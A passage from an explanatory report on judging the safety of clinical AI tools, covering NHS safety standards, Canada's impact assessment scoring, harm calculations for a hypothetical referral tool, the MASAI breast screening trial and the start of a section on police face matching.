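| Safety case (the evidence that the risks are under control) | One for the product, which all its customers can use | A separate one for each product it uses |
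| Safeguards that depend on the hospital | Tell the hospital about them | Assess them and put them in place |

The last row matters most for the referral tool. Its manufacturer might count on a nurse to confirm every "routine" label, but it can't employ that nurse. NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that the manufacturer must tell the hospital about any safeguard it has transferred to it. If the hospital never adds the check to its rota, the manufacturer's safety case describes a protection that no patient receives. The hospital should therefore list each transferred safeguard from the manufacturer's file, along with who performs it and how many hours they have.

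Oskrochi and colleagues call both standards legal requirements, but NHS England describes a weaker duty for health bodies to "have regard to" the current versions. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to require compliance, including from suppliers. NHS England is now revising the standards, and its focus groups identified AI governance as one of the gaps.

Organisations often have no record of having done this work. In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England, and 178 reported using 14,747 digital tools in total. Where the answers were complete enough to judge, 17.3% of tools had safety case reports under both standards, about 13% had one under a single standard, and 70.1% had neither. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance for every tool, and 16 reported no compliance for any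 tool.

These figures cover all kinds of health software, so the rate for AI tools could be higher or lower. An old tool with no safety case may also have worked well for years. Two of the four researchers sell clinical safety services, so they have an interest in the result, although the counts came from the organisations themselves. Having the documents does not guarantee that the safeguards work. The researchers did not assess the quality of the safety cases, and they know of some that organisations had copied from elsewhere or failed to update after a change.

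NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* states that any health organisation considering a product can request the manufacturer's safety documentation and should receive it. But one organisation told Oskrochi and colleagues that it did not ask for this documentation when buying software, because suppliers should provide it by default, and that it did not record whether they had. Others had no central register of their clinical systems. A hospital without a register may struggle to find and switch off a faulty tool everywhere it is running.

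BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, a follow-up analysis from August 2026, found that NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, had an average of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers. The earlier survey found an average of 107 tools per trust, or roughly 80 for each officer. An officer who did nothing else would have about three working days a year for each tool. The actual time may be less, because most officers fitted the work around other duties, and 22 organisations could not say how much time they spent on the standards.

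There is similar evidence outside hospitals. The *ADM impact assessment* (2026) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, refers to organisations implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A promise that staff will provide a safeguard is therefore weak evidence that they do. The hospital should give the safeguard no credit until it has seen the rota, the budget and the results of a trial.

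### Canada's deduction for mitigation

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire for automated decisions, gives departments credit for safeguards. It has up to 169 points for risk and up to 77 for mitigation. Under the May 2026 guidance from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, a department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can deduct 15% from its risk score. Below 80%, it gets no deduction. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level: up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

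Suppose a system scores 90 points for risk. That is 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. If the department has 62 of the 77 mitigation points, or 80.5%, the calculation becomes:

90 × 0.85 = 76.5

76.5 / 169 = 45%

The system drops to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, or 79.2%, it would have stayed at Level III. One point on a questionnaire can therefore change what the department has to do:

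| Measure | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a system makes or assists the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation | General | General, plus reasons for each refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside experts who review the system | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
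| Staff training | Basic | Basic | Technical and recurring | Technical and recurring |
| Who may make the final decision | The system | The system | A human | A human |
| Contingency plans | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who approves the system | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | The department's top official | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The figures for outside experts and the contingency plans come from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The other rows follow the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the 2025 amendment, so the rules in force may differ in detail.

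In this example, the department no longer needs recurring training, a contingency plan or a human to make the final decision, because it reported other safeguards. Those may do nothing to replace the ones it drops. The mitigation score also adds together measures as different as consultations, data quality, privacy and appeals. A department can lose 15 of the 77 points and still get the full deduction, so strong privacy measures can offset a weak appeals process, though they do little for a person whom the system wrongly refuses a benefit.

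The formula has some advantages. It gives departments a reason to build safeguards early, and it limits how much they gain from doing so, since a system with the maximum risk score stays at Level IV even after the deduction. A department also has to complete a new assessment to lower its level; carrying out the measures required at that level isn't enough.

Whether the deduction is deserved depends on who checks the answers. Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, first at the start of the design phase, when many safeguards can only be plans, and again before launch. They must publish the final results. From Level II upwards, outside experts also check the answers and confirm the impact level, and the department must address any discrepancies they find before the review continues.

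However, the department chooses the experts and may pay them, and they can assess the supporting documents without repeating any tests. The deduction can also remove the need for outside review altogether. A system with 48 risk points has 28% of the maximum, which puts it at Level II. The deduction lowers its score to 24%, which is Level I, so no outside expert has to check the department's answers about its safeguards, even though those answers earned the deduction.

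Self-declared answers are good enough for deciding which systems to examine first, but they don't justify removing a safeguard. It would be better to calculate the level without the deduction, have the experts review the system at that level, and apply the deduction only for safeguards they have seen working. This would cost more, and some low-risk systems would go through a review they didn't need. The hospital has less reason to accept a general deduction, because it can measure how much each safeguard reduces permanent harm.

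### Credit the callback to both sides

In the running example, a nurse phones every patient who has spent four weeks in the routine queue, asks about new or worsening symptoms and moves anyone who may need urgent care. The nurse finds some of the patients in the wrong queue while full treatment is still possible, which cuts the permanent share from 40% to 25%. The callback doesn't change how many patients join the wrong queue.

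The hospital doesn't need AI to make these calls. Present practice causes 160 permanent harms a year without the callback. With it, the figure would be:

400 × 0.25 = 100 permanent harms a year

The callback alone would prevent 60 permanent harms a year, so the hospital must add it to the comparator as well as to the tool. Otherwise, a tool that missed exactly as many patients as staff do would appear to prevent those 60 harms. Service for group B could also get worse without the reported harms rising. The hospital could leave 128 of that group's urgent patients in the wrong queue, compared with 80 today, and still report no more than today's 32 permanent harms. Once the comparator includes the callback, the hospital has to judge the tool against 80 permanent harms in group A and 20 in group B.

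The hospital should base its decision on a comparison that includes the callback both with and without the tool. A manager may object that the hospital would never pay for the callback without the tool, so the fair comparison is with current practice, which has no callback. That objection has some merit if the tool really frees up the money, and the hospital can report that comparison separately. But if the hospital decided on that basis, it could withhold an affordable safeguard from patients for years and then present it as a benefit of the tool.

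The same rule applies to any safeguard that would work without the AI. The nurse's check of the tool's labels counts only on the tool's side of the comparison, because staff already read every letter once under present practice. If the hospital added a second nurse to check the first, it would also have to consider how much a second reader could improve present practice. The authority to suspend the tool has no equivalent in present practice, because it addresses a risk that only the tool creates.

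The hospital should also check the 25% figure separately for each group. The average could fall to 25% even if the callback did nothing for group B, with the permanent share staying at 40% in that group and falling to about 21% in group A. A call after four weeks will also come too late more often if the cancers the tool misses grow faster than those staff miss.

The best way to find out is to start the callback before the tool arrives. Patients would benefit at once. With a year's 400 missed cases, a measured share of 25% would have a 95% interval of about 21% to 29%. The hospital would then have a measured figure for the comparator and a callback that staff already know how to run.

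## Combine the findings into one decision

The hospital now knows how many urgent referrals the tool misses in each group, how many of those errors the nurses catch and how many of the rest do permanent harm. It could combine these figures into a decision by setting minimum conditions, giving the tool a weighted score or calculating the expected harm. The same tool can pass under one method and fail under another.

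### Minimum conditions

A hospital that uses minimum conditions approves a tool only if it meets all of them. The hospital might require a sensitivity of at least 75% in each group and a switch that staff have tried. A good result on one condition can't make up for a failure on another, so the hospital would reject a tool with a sensitivity below 75% in group B, however well it did in group A.

The method works badly when the conditions apply to the wrong things. If the hospital demanded a catch rate of 50%, it would reject the referral tool, because nurses catch only 20% of its errors. It would also reject a far better tool that missed ten urgent patients a year if nurses caught only four of them. The hospital should therefore set its main condition on the harm each group suffers. It needs separate conditions for things a count of harms leaves out, such as whether the use is lawful. Minimum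 conditions also can't rank two tools that both pass.

### Weighted scores

Multi-criteria decision analysis gives each option one score for all its benefits and risks. Chisholm, Sharry and Phillips (2022), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Benefit-Risk Analysis by National Regulatory Authorities*, recommend it to drug regulators because it makes trade-offs explicit and lets other people audit them. The usual formula is:

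V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each v is the option's result on one criterion, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each w is that criterion's weight. The weights add up to 1. To put a result on the scale, the analyst calculates:

v = (result − worst result) / (best result − worst result)

If a sensitivity of 50% is the worst result and 100% the best, a sensitivity of 80% scores 0.6. *Estimating the value of medical treatments to patients* defines a weight as the importance of moving from the worst result to the best, so choosing weights makes sense only after fixing both ends of each scale.

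Suppose a hospital scores two other tools on the five factors and gives each factor the same weight:

| | Weight | Tool P | Tool Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency across groups | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Reversibility | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Human control | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Limits on change | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Organisational safeguards | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Weighted score | | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Tool P wins despite having the worst possible result for consistency across groups. A minimum of 0.5 on each factor would have ruled it out.

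Drug researchers know this weakness well. Menzies, Saint-Hilary and Mozgunov (2022), in *A comparison of various aggregation functions in multi-criteria decision analysis*, point out that a weighted sum can favour a treatment with no benefit or with extreme risk. One alternative they tested multiplies the scores, using the weights as powers:

V = v₁^w₁ × v₂^w₂ × … × vₙ^wₙ

Tool P now scores 0 and tool Q still scores 0.70. In the researchers' simulations, this formula gave more sensible recommendations than the weighted sum in most scenarios. But it excludes an option only when a score is exactly zero. If P scored 0.1 for consistency, its total would be 0.58, higher than the total for a tool that scored 0.5 on everything. The hospital would have to set the zero point at the worst result it could accept, which amounts to imposing a minimum condition.

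The weights can also depend on the method used to obtain them. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs* describes a study by Fedyaeva and colleagues, who asked 25 Russian health officials about the importance of ten criteria. The officials first rated each criterion separately, then divided points among the criteria according to how much the range of results on each one mattered. The two methods produced different rankings.

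A more basic problem for the referral tool is that the effect of one factor depends on another, which a weighted sum ignores. Raising the nurses' catch rate from 20% to 40% would keep another 40 patients a year out of the wrong queue if the tool missed 200, but only four if it missed 20. A weighted sum would rise by the same amount in both cases. The hospital can still use weighted scores to choose between tools that both pass its rule on harm but differ in price or in how much work they create for staff.

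### Net benefit

Decision curve analysis puts correct detections and false alarms on one scale. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a review of 32 measures, counts a measure of this kind among the essentials that developers should report. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the formula:

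net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence) × w

w = t / (1 − t)

Here t is the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would act. A doctor who orders a biopsy when the risk of cancer reaches 10% treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so w is 1/9. In their example, 10% of men have a dangerous prostate cancer, and a test detects 40% of these cancers with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Its net benefit is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. A decision curve repeats the calculation over a range of thresholds, because doctors and patients differ in how much they fear each error.

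A hypothetical case in the FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) shows why the exchange rate matters. A blood test would let some women with suspicious mammograms put off a biopsy. In a study of 400 women, it correctly spared 225 an immediate biopsy but cleared three who had cancer, so the manufacturer could claim 75 benefits for each harm. The FDA objects that this ratio does not weigh a delayed cancer diagnosis against an avoided biopsy, and suggests that it might find the test not approvable. The test does more good than harm if one delayed diagnosis is as bad as 49 biopsies (a threshold of 2%), but more harm than good if it is as bad as 99 (a threshold of 1%).

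The same method also works without assuming that the referral tool raises as many false alarms as staff do. Suppose the hospital thinks an urgent appointment is worthwhile for any patient with at least a 5% chance of urgent disease. Missing an urgent patient is then as bad as 19 false alarms. With the nurse's check, the tool would leave 160 urgent patients in the wrong queue instead of 400, which would offset up to 4,560 extra false alarms a year (240 × 19). The nurses' unnecessary upgrades count towards that limit.

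Net benefit can also mislead when the analyst pools groups. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of two groups of 100,000 people, half of them ill. Doctors could treat the people whom a model flagged or treat everybody. Using the model had a higher pooled net benefit than treating everybody, 0.4693 against 0.4667. But treatment added 60 points to a sick person's quality of life in one group and 45 in the other, and the model missed more cases in the group that gained more. Once the researchers counted those points, treating everybody was slightly better.

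Wang and colleagues recommend calculating net benefit for each group. If the same option is best in every group, pooling can't reverse the result. If the best option differs, the analyst can calculate how much more a detected case would have to be worth in one group than in the other to change the overall decision. Wang and colleagues tried this on SCORE2, a model that predicts heart disease, using a threshold they chose so that the best option would differ between men and women. Using the model to choose whom to treat was better for women, and treating everybody was better for men. The pooled result favoured the model, and would be wrong only if treatment helped men more than 2.16 times as much as women. Trial evidence put that ratio at about 1.87.

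### The calculation for the referral tool

Because the hospital's rule concerns permanent harm, it needs a formula that follows each error to its result:

permanent harms = urgent cases × system's error rate × (1 − catch rate) × permanent share

For group B with the tool and the nurse's check, but without the callback, this gives:

400 × 0.20 × (1 − 0.20) × 0.40 = 25.6 a year

For present practice, the "system" is the staff, with an error rate of 20%. Their catch rate is zero because that figure already allows for the mistakes they correct. The callback lowers the permanent share from 40% to 25% on both sides. The table gives permanent harms a year:

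| | A, no callback | B, no callback | Total, no callback | A, callback | B, callback | Total, callback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice | 128 | 32 | 160 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| AI with the nurse's check | 38.4 | 25.6 | 64 | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| AI at its change limit | 43.5 | 26.9 | 70.4 | 27.2 | 16.8 | 44 |
| AI if it detects only 71% in group B | 38.4 | 37.1 | 75.5 | 24 | 23.2 | 47.2 |

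Fractions of a person are averages over many years. In group B's test, the tool detected 80 of 100 urgent cases, and the last row uses the lower bound of that result.

Overall, the tool cuts permanent harm by 60%, with or without the callback, and keeps nearly all of that gain at its change limit. For group B, the expected harm falls by only 20%, and at the lower bound it rises by 16%. The hospital can call the improvement for group B likely, but the test has not shown it.

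If the tool detects 75% of group B's urgent cases, the nurse's check leaves as many of the group's patients in the wrong queue as today. If the hospital had no opinion beforehand about the tool's sensitivity in group B, detecting 80 of 100 urgent cases makes it about 86% likely that the true sensitivity is above this 75% break-even point.

A test on about 290 urgent cases from group B would raise the lower bound to 75%, provided the tool still detected 80% of them. But a tool whose true sensitivity is exactly 80% has only about an even chance of detecting that many. The manufacturer would need between 500 and 600 cases to give such a tool an 80% chance of passing. The manufacturer should use a fresh sample rather than add to the first 100 cases, so that the tool doesn't get extra chances to pass by luck.

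The total alone would be a very poor guide. If the tool detected only 5% of the urgent cases in group B, permanent harm in that group would rise from 20 to 76 with the callback. Harm in group A would still be 24, so the total would be 100, the same as today. Giving extra weight to group B would not solve this either. At the lower bound, group A gains 56 and group B loses 3.2, so a harm in group B would have to count 17.5 times as much as one in group A before the losses cancelled the gains. Few people would defend such a weight, yet many would object to making group B worse off. Those who object are relying on a minimum condition, that group B must not end up worse off, and the hospital should state it explicitly.

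### What would change the verdict

The catch rate makes little difference to the total. Even if the nurses caught nothing, the total would fall from 100 to 50 with the callback. For group B, however, the whole gain depends on them:

| Catch rate | Harms in B, expected | Harms in B, at 71% sensitivity | Sensitivity at which B breaks even | Verdict for B (20 today) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 29 | 80% | No gain expected |
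| 10% | 18 | 26.1 | 78% | Gain expected, not shown |
| 20% | 16 | 23.2 | 75% | Gain expected, not shown |
| 30% | 14 | 20.3 | 71% | Gain expected, narrowly not shown |
| 40% | 12 | 17.4 | 67% | Gain shown |

The verdict changes at a catch rate of about 31%. The hospital's test with planted errors gave a range of 13% to 29% for group B, so even the top of that range falls just short. Instead of testing the tool on more letters, the hospital could try to pass by improving the nurses' check. If nurses then caught at least 41 of 100 planted errors from group B, the lower bound for the catch rate would be above 31%.

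The hospital should also find the point at which each of the other inputs would change the result:

| Input | Value used | Group B stops gaining | The total stops falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's sensitivity in group B | 80% | 75% | 5% |
| Staff's own miss rate in both groups | 20% | 16% | 8% |
| Permanent share of the tool's errors | 25% | 31% | 63% |

Each row changes only one input. The overall gain would remain under almost any plausible error, but a plausible error could eliminate the gain for group B. If the diseases the tool misses in that group progress a little faster than those staff miss, the permanent share could easily reach 31%.

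### The possible decisions

The FDA's guidance includes a worksheet of nine questions for its reviewers. Reviewers first look for evidence of a benefit, then assess the risks and the uncertainty about both. If they can't conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks, they consider patients' preferences and the alternatives, then extra safeguards, then studies after approval. The last question is whether the device has a benefit in a narrower use. If it does, the reviewers start again with that use. Otherwise, they refuse the device.

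The hospital has similar choices. The harms in this table include the callback:

| Decision | When it is appropriate | Permanent harms a year in A | In B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | The evidence shows that the tool meets the rule | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Approve with conditions | The tool meets the rule only while particular safeguards stay in place | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Narrow the use to group A | The tool meets the rule for patients whom staff can identify | 24 | 20 | 44 |
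| Defer | Better evidence could settle the question soon | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Refuse | The tool fails and no affordable change would fix it | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The hospital counts an unclear result as a failure under its own rule, so it can't yet use the tool for group B. Deferring the whole decision would protect group B but leave 56 more patients a year in group A with permanent harm. The hospital should therefore use the tool only for group A while the manufacturer tests it on more letters from group B. This would still prevent 56 of the 60 harms that the tool could prevent. Approval for group A should require that the nurse's check and the callback run as tested and that the tool stay within its change limit.

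The FDA's guidance supports narrowing a device's use when people can identify the patients who benefit. In one hypothetical example, a brain implant helps people in the early stages of dementia much more than those in later stages, and the agency suggests limiting its use to the first group. In a real case the guidance describes, the FDA refused an implanted heart monitor. The monitor saved patients about three days in hospital, but the operation to insert it required a two-day stay, and similar devices needed no operation. The FDA decided that saving one day did not justify the surgical risk.

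There is a serious argument for including group B at once. Vickers and colleagues hold that a decision-maker should generally choose the option with the highest expected benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. If two bus routes take 30 and 35 minutes on average, a person in a hurry should take the faster one without waiting for more data. On the expected figures, keeping the tool away from group B leads to four more permanent harms a year among the very patients the rule is meant to protect.

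Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, offer a way to judge whether more evidence is worth having, by comparing the expected result of the decision people would make after a study with that of the best decision they could make now. For group B, knowing the tool's sensitivity exactly would prevent only about one permanent harm every four years, and waiting a year to find out would cause far more harm than that. Knowing the sensitivity would change the decision only if the tool were worse than the staff, and in that case the tool would probably be only slightly worse.

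This calculation counts only the uncertainty from testing 100 cases. It leaves out the possibility that the test letters were unusual, or that the tool's errors in group B are more dangerous than those of the staff. The hospital also promised not to gamble with one group's safety, and that promise would protect nobody if the hospital dropped it as soon as the odds looked good. But the argument is right that delay does harm, so the hospital should set a date for the new test.

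A regulator might accept more uncertainty. The FDA's *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* (2019) lists the benefits of earlier access as a factor in its decisions. For some devices that meet an unmet need, the agency may let a manufacturer collect part of the evidence after approval, and it can withdraw the approval if the manufacturer doesn't. The guidance also notes that these studies often have trouble recruiting patients, who can get the device without joining one. Before a hospital approves a tool on these terms, it should make sure that somebody will collect the data.

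### What the record must contain

Someone who took no part in the decision should be able to repeat it from the record. The hospital should write down:

- the version of the tool, its intended use and the patients it excludes
- the comparator and the acceptance rule, with the date on which the hospital set them
- each input for each group, with its source, its range of uncertainty and the number of cases behind it
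- the safeguards that the hospital counted, and whether it counted them for present practice too
- the results for each group, including the lower bounds and the points at which the verdict would change
- the harms that the calculation leaves out, such as extra weeks of pain
- the decision, its conditions, the person responsible for each condition and the reasons for rejecting the other options
- the names of those who decided, and any disagreement among them

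In its worksheet, the FDA asks reviewers to explain in words how uncertainty affected their assessment. The hospital should do the same, because a table of results does not show why the hospital chose to protect group B from a risk that was probably small.

### Objections to adding up harms

Some people object that a benefit to one patient can't make up for a harm to another. The hospital's rule takes account of this between groups but not between individuals. The comparison of nurses who saw the tool's labels with nurses who didn't suggests that, each year, about 60 patients whom staff would now find would wait in the wrong queue because of the tool, while about 300 whom staff now miss would reach the right one. With the callback, that means the tool would cause about 15 permanent harms a year and prevent about 75.

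The best reply is that nobody knows in advance who these patients will be. Before a doctor sends the letter, an urgent patient in group A faces a 5% chance of permanent harm without the tool and 1.5% with it. In group B, the chance falls from 5% to an expected 4%. Each patient would have reason to choose the tool on those odds. But this reply fails for any patient whose own odds get worse, for instance because the tool misreads letters from one medical practice. Those patients have a real complaint, even if the hospital never thought to count them as a group.

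Someone who accepts adding up benefits across people may still want to give priority to those who are worst off. This can sometimes be done with little loss of overall benefit. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024) modelled lung cancer screening in which only 3% of people could have a scan, and varied how many scans went to the most deprived fifth of the population. Across the best available policies, the overall benefit varied by the equivalent of 0.8 healthy people per 10,000, while the benefit to the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2. A hospital should look for improvements like this before it argues about principle.

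A different objection is that rights can't be measured and traded against benefits. A patient's right to have a person reconsider a decision is no weaker because the tool prevents harm to somebody else, so lawfulness has to be settled before the calculation. A court or regulator can still use the figures to judge whether an interference with a right is proportionate.

Critics also say that precise figures conceal guesses, and the formula does rest on an easily overlooked assumption that the errors nurses catch are as dangerous as those they miss. With the callback in place, the tool's 80 errors in group B would cause 20 permanent harms if nurses caught none of them. If the 16 errors they do catch all concern slow diseases from which the patients would have recovered anyway, all 20 harms would remain. The hospital can check the assumption by recording which diseases the nurses catch. It should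 also report the result as "about 16, and possibly 23" rather than "16.0", which implies too much precision. A committee that decides by discussion would also have to guess how many errors the nurses catch, so refusing to calculate would not remove the guesses.

Finally, supporters of a tool often point out that refusing it also leads to deaths. In the example, refusal would leave 60 more people a year with permanent harm than full use would, and a committee may overlook them because no one will trace their harm to its decision. The comparator already includes these people, so the committee should not count them again as a reason to lower the standard. Their number is still a reason for the hospital to act quickly and to look for a partial approval first. A company that has not tested its product can also misuse the argument by claiming that every month of testing kills patients. That claim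 is only as strong as the evidence that the product works, and the company has so far tested 100 cases for group B.

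## Two real systems put through the procedure

The procedure requires figures that are rarely all available for a real system. The effects of AI in breast cancer screening are unusually well documented because researchers have tested it in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. British police made more than half a million face searches on their national database between 2018 and 2024, but there is far less evidence of what those searches achieved.

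### Breast cancer screening: the trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, and this double reading is the comparator. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* points out that several countries struggle to maintain it because they lack experienced breast radiologists.

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared double reading with a process in which software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious areas. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one process or the other.

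*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening and to kill more of the women who have them, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. Their rate is therefore a reasonable, though imperfect, proxy for permanent harm.

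| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, which also reports that the AI process cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which was less clear. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They recalled 2.2% of women for further tests with AI and 2.0% without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

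The researchers decided in advance that the AI process would pass if its interval cancer rate was no more than 20% above the rate for double reading. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the process passed by a small margin. For every 100,000 women screened, the AI process could plausibly lead to between 62 fewer interval cancers and 32 more.

ecancer reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening. The trial did not establish this, because chance could easily explain a difference of that size (p = 0.41). It did show that the AI process is unlikely to be more than 20% worse.

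The referral hospital would reject the AI process on this result alone, because its rule requires a demonstrated fall in permanent harm, and an unclear result fails. A screening programme with too few radiologists has a good reason to choose the "no worse" rule instead, because its alternative may be longer waits or a single reader without AI. But the saved time counts as a benefit only if patients gain from it. Jessie Gommers, the trial's lead author, told reporters that radiologists could move to other work, "which might shorten the waiting times for patients" (AJMC). A programme that wants to count this benefit should measure waiting times.

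Larger studies support the gain in detection but are weaker evidence that AI caused it. PRAIM, the German study in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, covered 463,094 women at 12 sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. However, they chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed in unrecorded ways. The expert panel also cites a non-randomised study in which detection rose by 17%, false positives fell by 32% and reading workload fell by 34%. The agreement between countries is reassuring, but a rise in detection alone can't show that fewer women come to harm.

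### What the trial leaves open

Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. Density matters because dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram. The result is encouraging but less precise than the trial's size suggests, because sensitivity is calculated only from women with cancer. The published rates imply about 420 cancers in the AI group. If a quarter of them were in women with one level of density, the 95% interval for sensitivity among those women would be about 16 percentage points wide.

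The trial did not collect data on ethnicity, and it used one AI product with one type of mammography machine. These gaps don't invalidate the Swedish result, but a programme in a more diverse city can't assume it holds for all its patients. The programme could check this by running the software on several years of its own stored mammograms, for which it already knows who developed cancer, and comparing the results by ethnic group and machine.

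A harder problem is overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. She may have surgery and radiotherapy she didn't need, and neither can be undone. Doctors can't tell which cancers these are, so a trial counts each one as a correct detection.

Going by the published rates, radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it, in groups of nearly equal size. Interval cancers fell from 93 to 82. Even if earlier detection caused that whole fall, it would account for only about 11 of the 76 extra cancers found with AI. Of the other 65 or so, some would have been found at the next screening or caused symptoms later, and others might never have done any harm.

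The higher sensitivity doesn't settle this question either. Sensitivity here is the share of all diagnosed cancers that radiologists found at screening, so finding harmless cancers also raises it. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, the 76 extra detections would have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 78.4%.

The expert panel regards finding the extra cancers as a benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This evidence is relevant because invasive cancers are generally more dangerous than those still confined to the milk ducts. But a slow invasive cancer that would never have caused trouble would also be small and confined to the breast. The next screening round would be more informative. If AI mainly brings diagnoses forward, radiologists should find fewer cancers in that round among the women who had the AI process. If they find just as many,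 more of the extra detections may have been overdiagnosis.

### The readers and the version

For the referral tool, the hospital had to multiply the error rate by the share of errors that nurses miss. That step is unnecessary for the process tested in MASAI, because the interval cancer rate already reflects how radiologists responded to the software, including any tendency to trust a low score too much. The result would not apply to a programme whose radiologists had less time or less experience.

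It would not carry over to a different reading arrangement either. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* identifies MASAI's software as Transpara and describes a study, ScreenTrustCAD, that tested AI as an extra reader. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any mammogram above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

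| Study | Who reads the mammogram | Who can still catch a cancer that the AI scores as low risk |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One radiologist, or two if the score is high | One radiologist, who works with the AI's output |
| PRAIM | Two radiologists, with AI if they choose | Two radiologists |
| ScreenTrustCAD, with AI as third reader | Two radiologists, then the AI | Two radiologists who have not seen the AI's result |

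MASAI's arrangement saves the most work but leaves the fewest people to notice an error. It also creates a staffing risk. Double reading for 100,000 women a year takes 200,000 readings, and a 44% cut removes 88,000 of them. A programme that lets the spare radiologists go and later has to switch off the software would need radiologists to do those 88,000 readings each year.

A programme that buys the product now is also likely to get a later version than the one tested, because the last women joined the trial in December 2022 and the interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. This delay is unavoidable, since interval cancers take up to two years to appear. The supplier could run each new version on the trial's stored mammograms and check within days whether it still gives high scores to the cancers that the tested version flagged, although this wouldn't show how radiologists react to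 the new scores.

On this evidence, a programme that resembles the Swedish one and has accepted the 20% margin can approve the AI process with conditions. The programme should keep two readers for high-risk mammograms, test each new version of the AI before use, check results by ethnic group and keep enough radiologists to return to double reading. A programme that wants to prevent more cancer deaths, rather than save radiologists' time, has less evidence to rely on, because the trial did not measure deaths.

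### Police face matching: how the search works

When British police have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop's camera or a witness's phone, they can search the Police National Database for similar faces. The database holds about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody, including people who were never convicted. Forces make around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

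The software, made by Cognitec, gives each stored photograph a similarity score and returns a list of the closest faces. Police can set a minimum score for faces to appear on the list. A trained operator then compares the pictures by eye and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer. The officer is supposed to treat the match as a lead and look for other evidence before acting.

The person wrongly arrested is someone in the database who looks like the suspect, so the figure to compare across groups is the false-match rate. This is the share of searches that return somebody even though the person in the picture isn't in the database.

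### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, to test the software, and the government published the NPL's report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), in December 2025. The NPL reused the Metropolitan Police's photographs of 401 volunteers from a 2022 evaluation of another company's software. It searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women from each of three ethnic groups. It made 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

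With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold it also returns a list of strangers whenever the person isn't in the database. The table gives the false-match rate for each group as the threshold falls:

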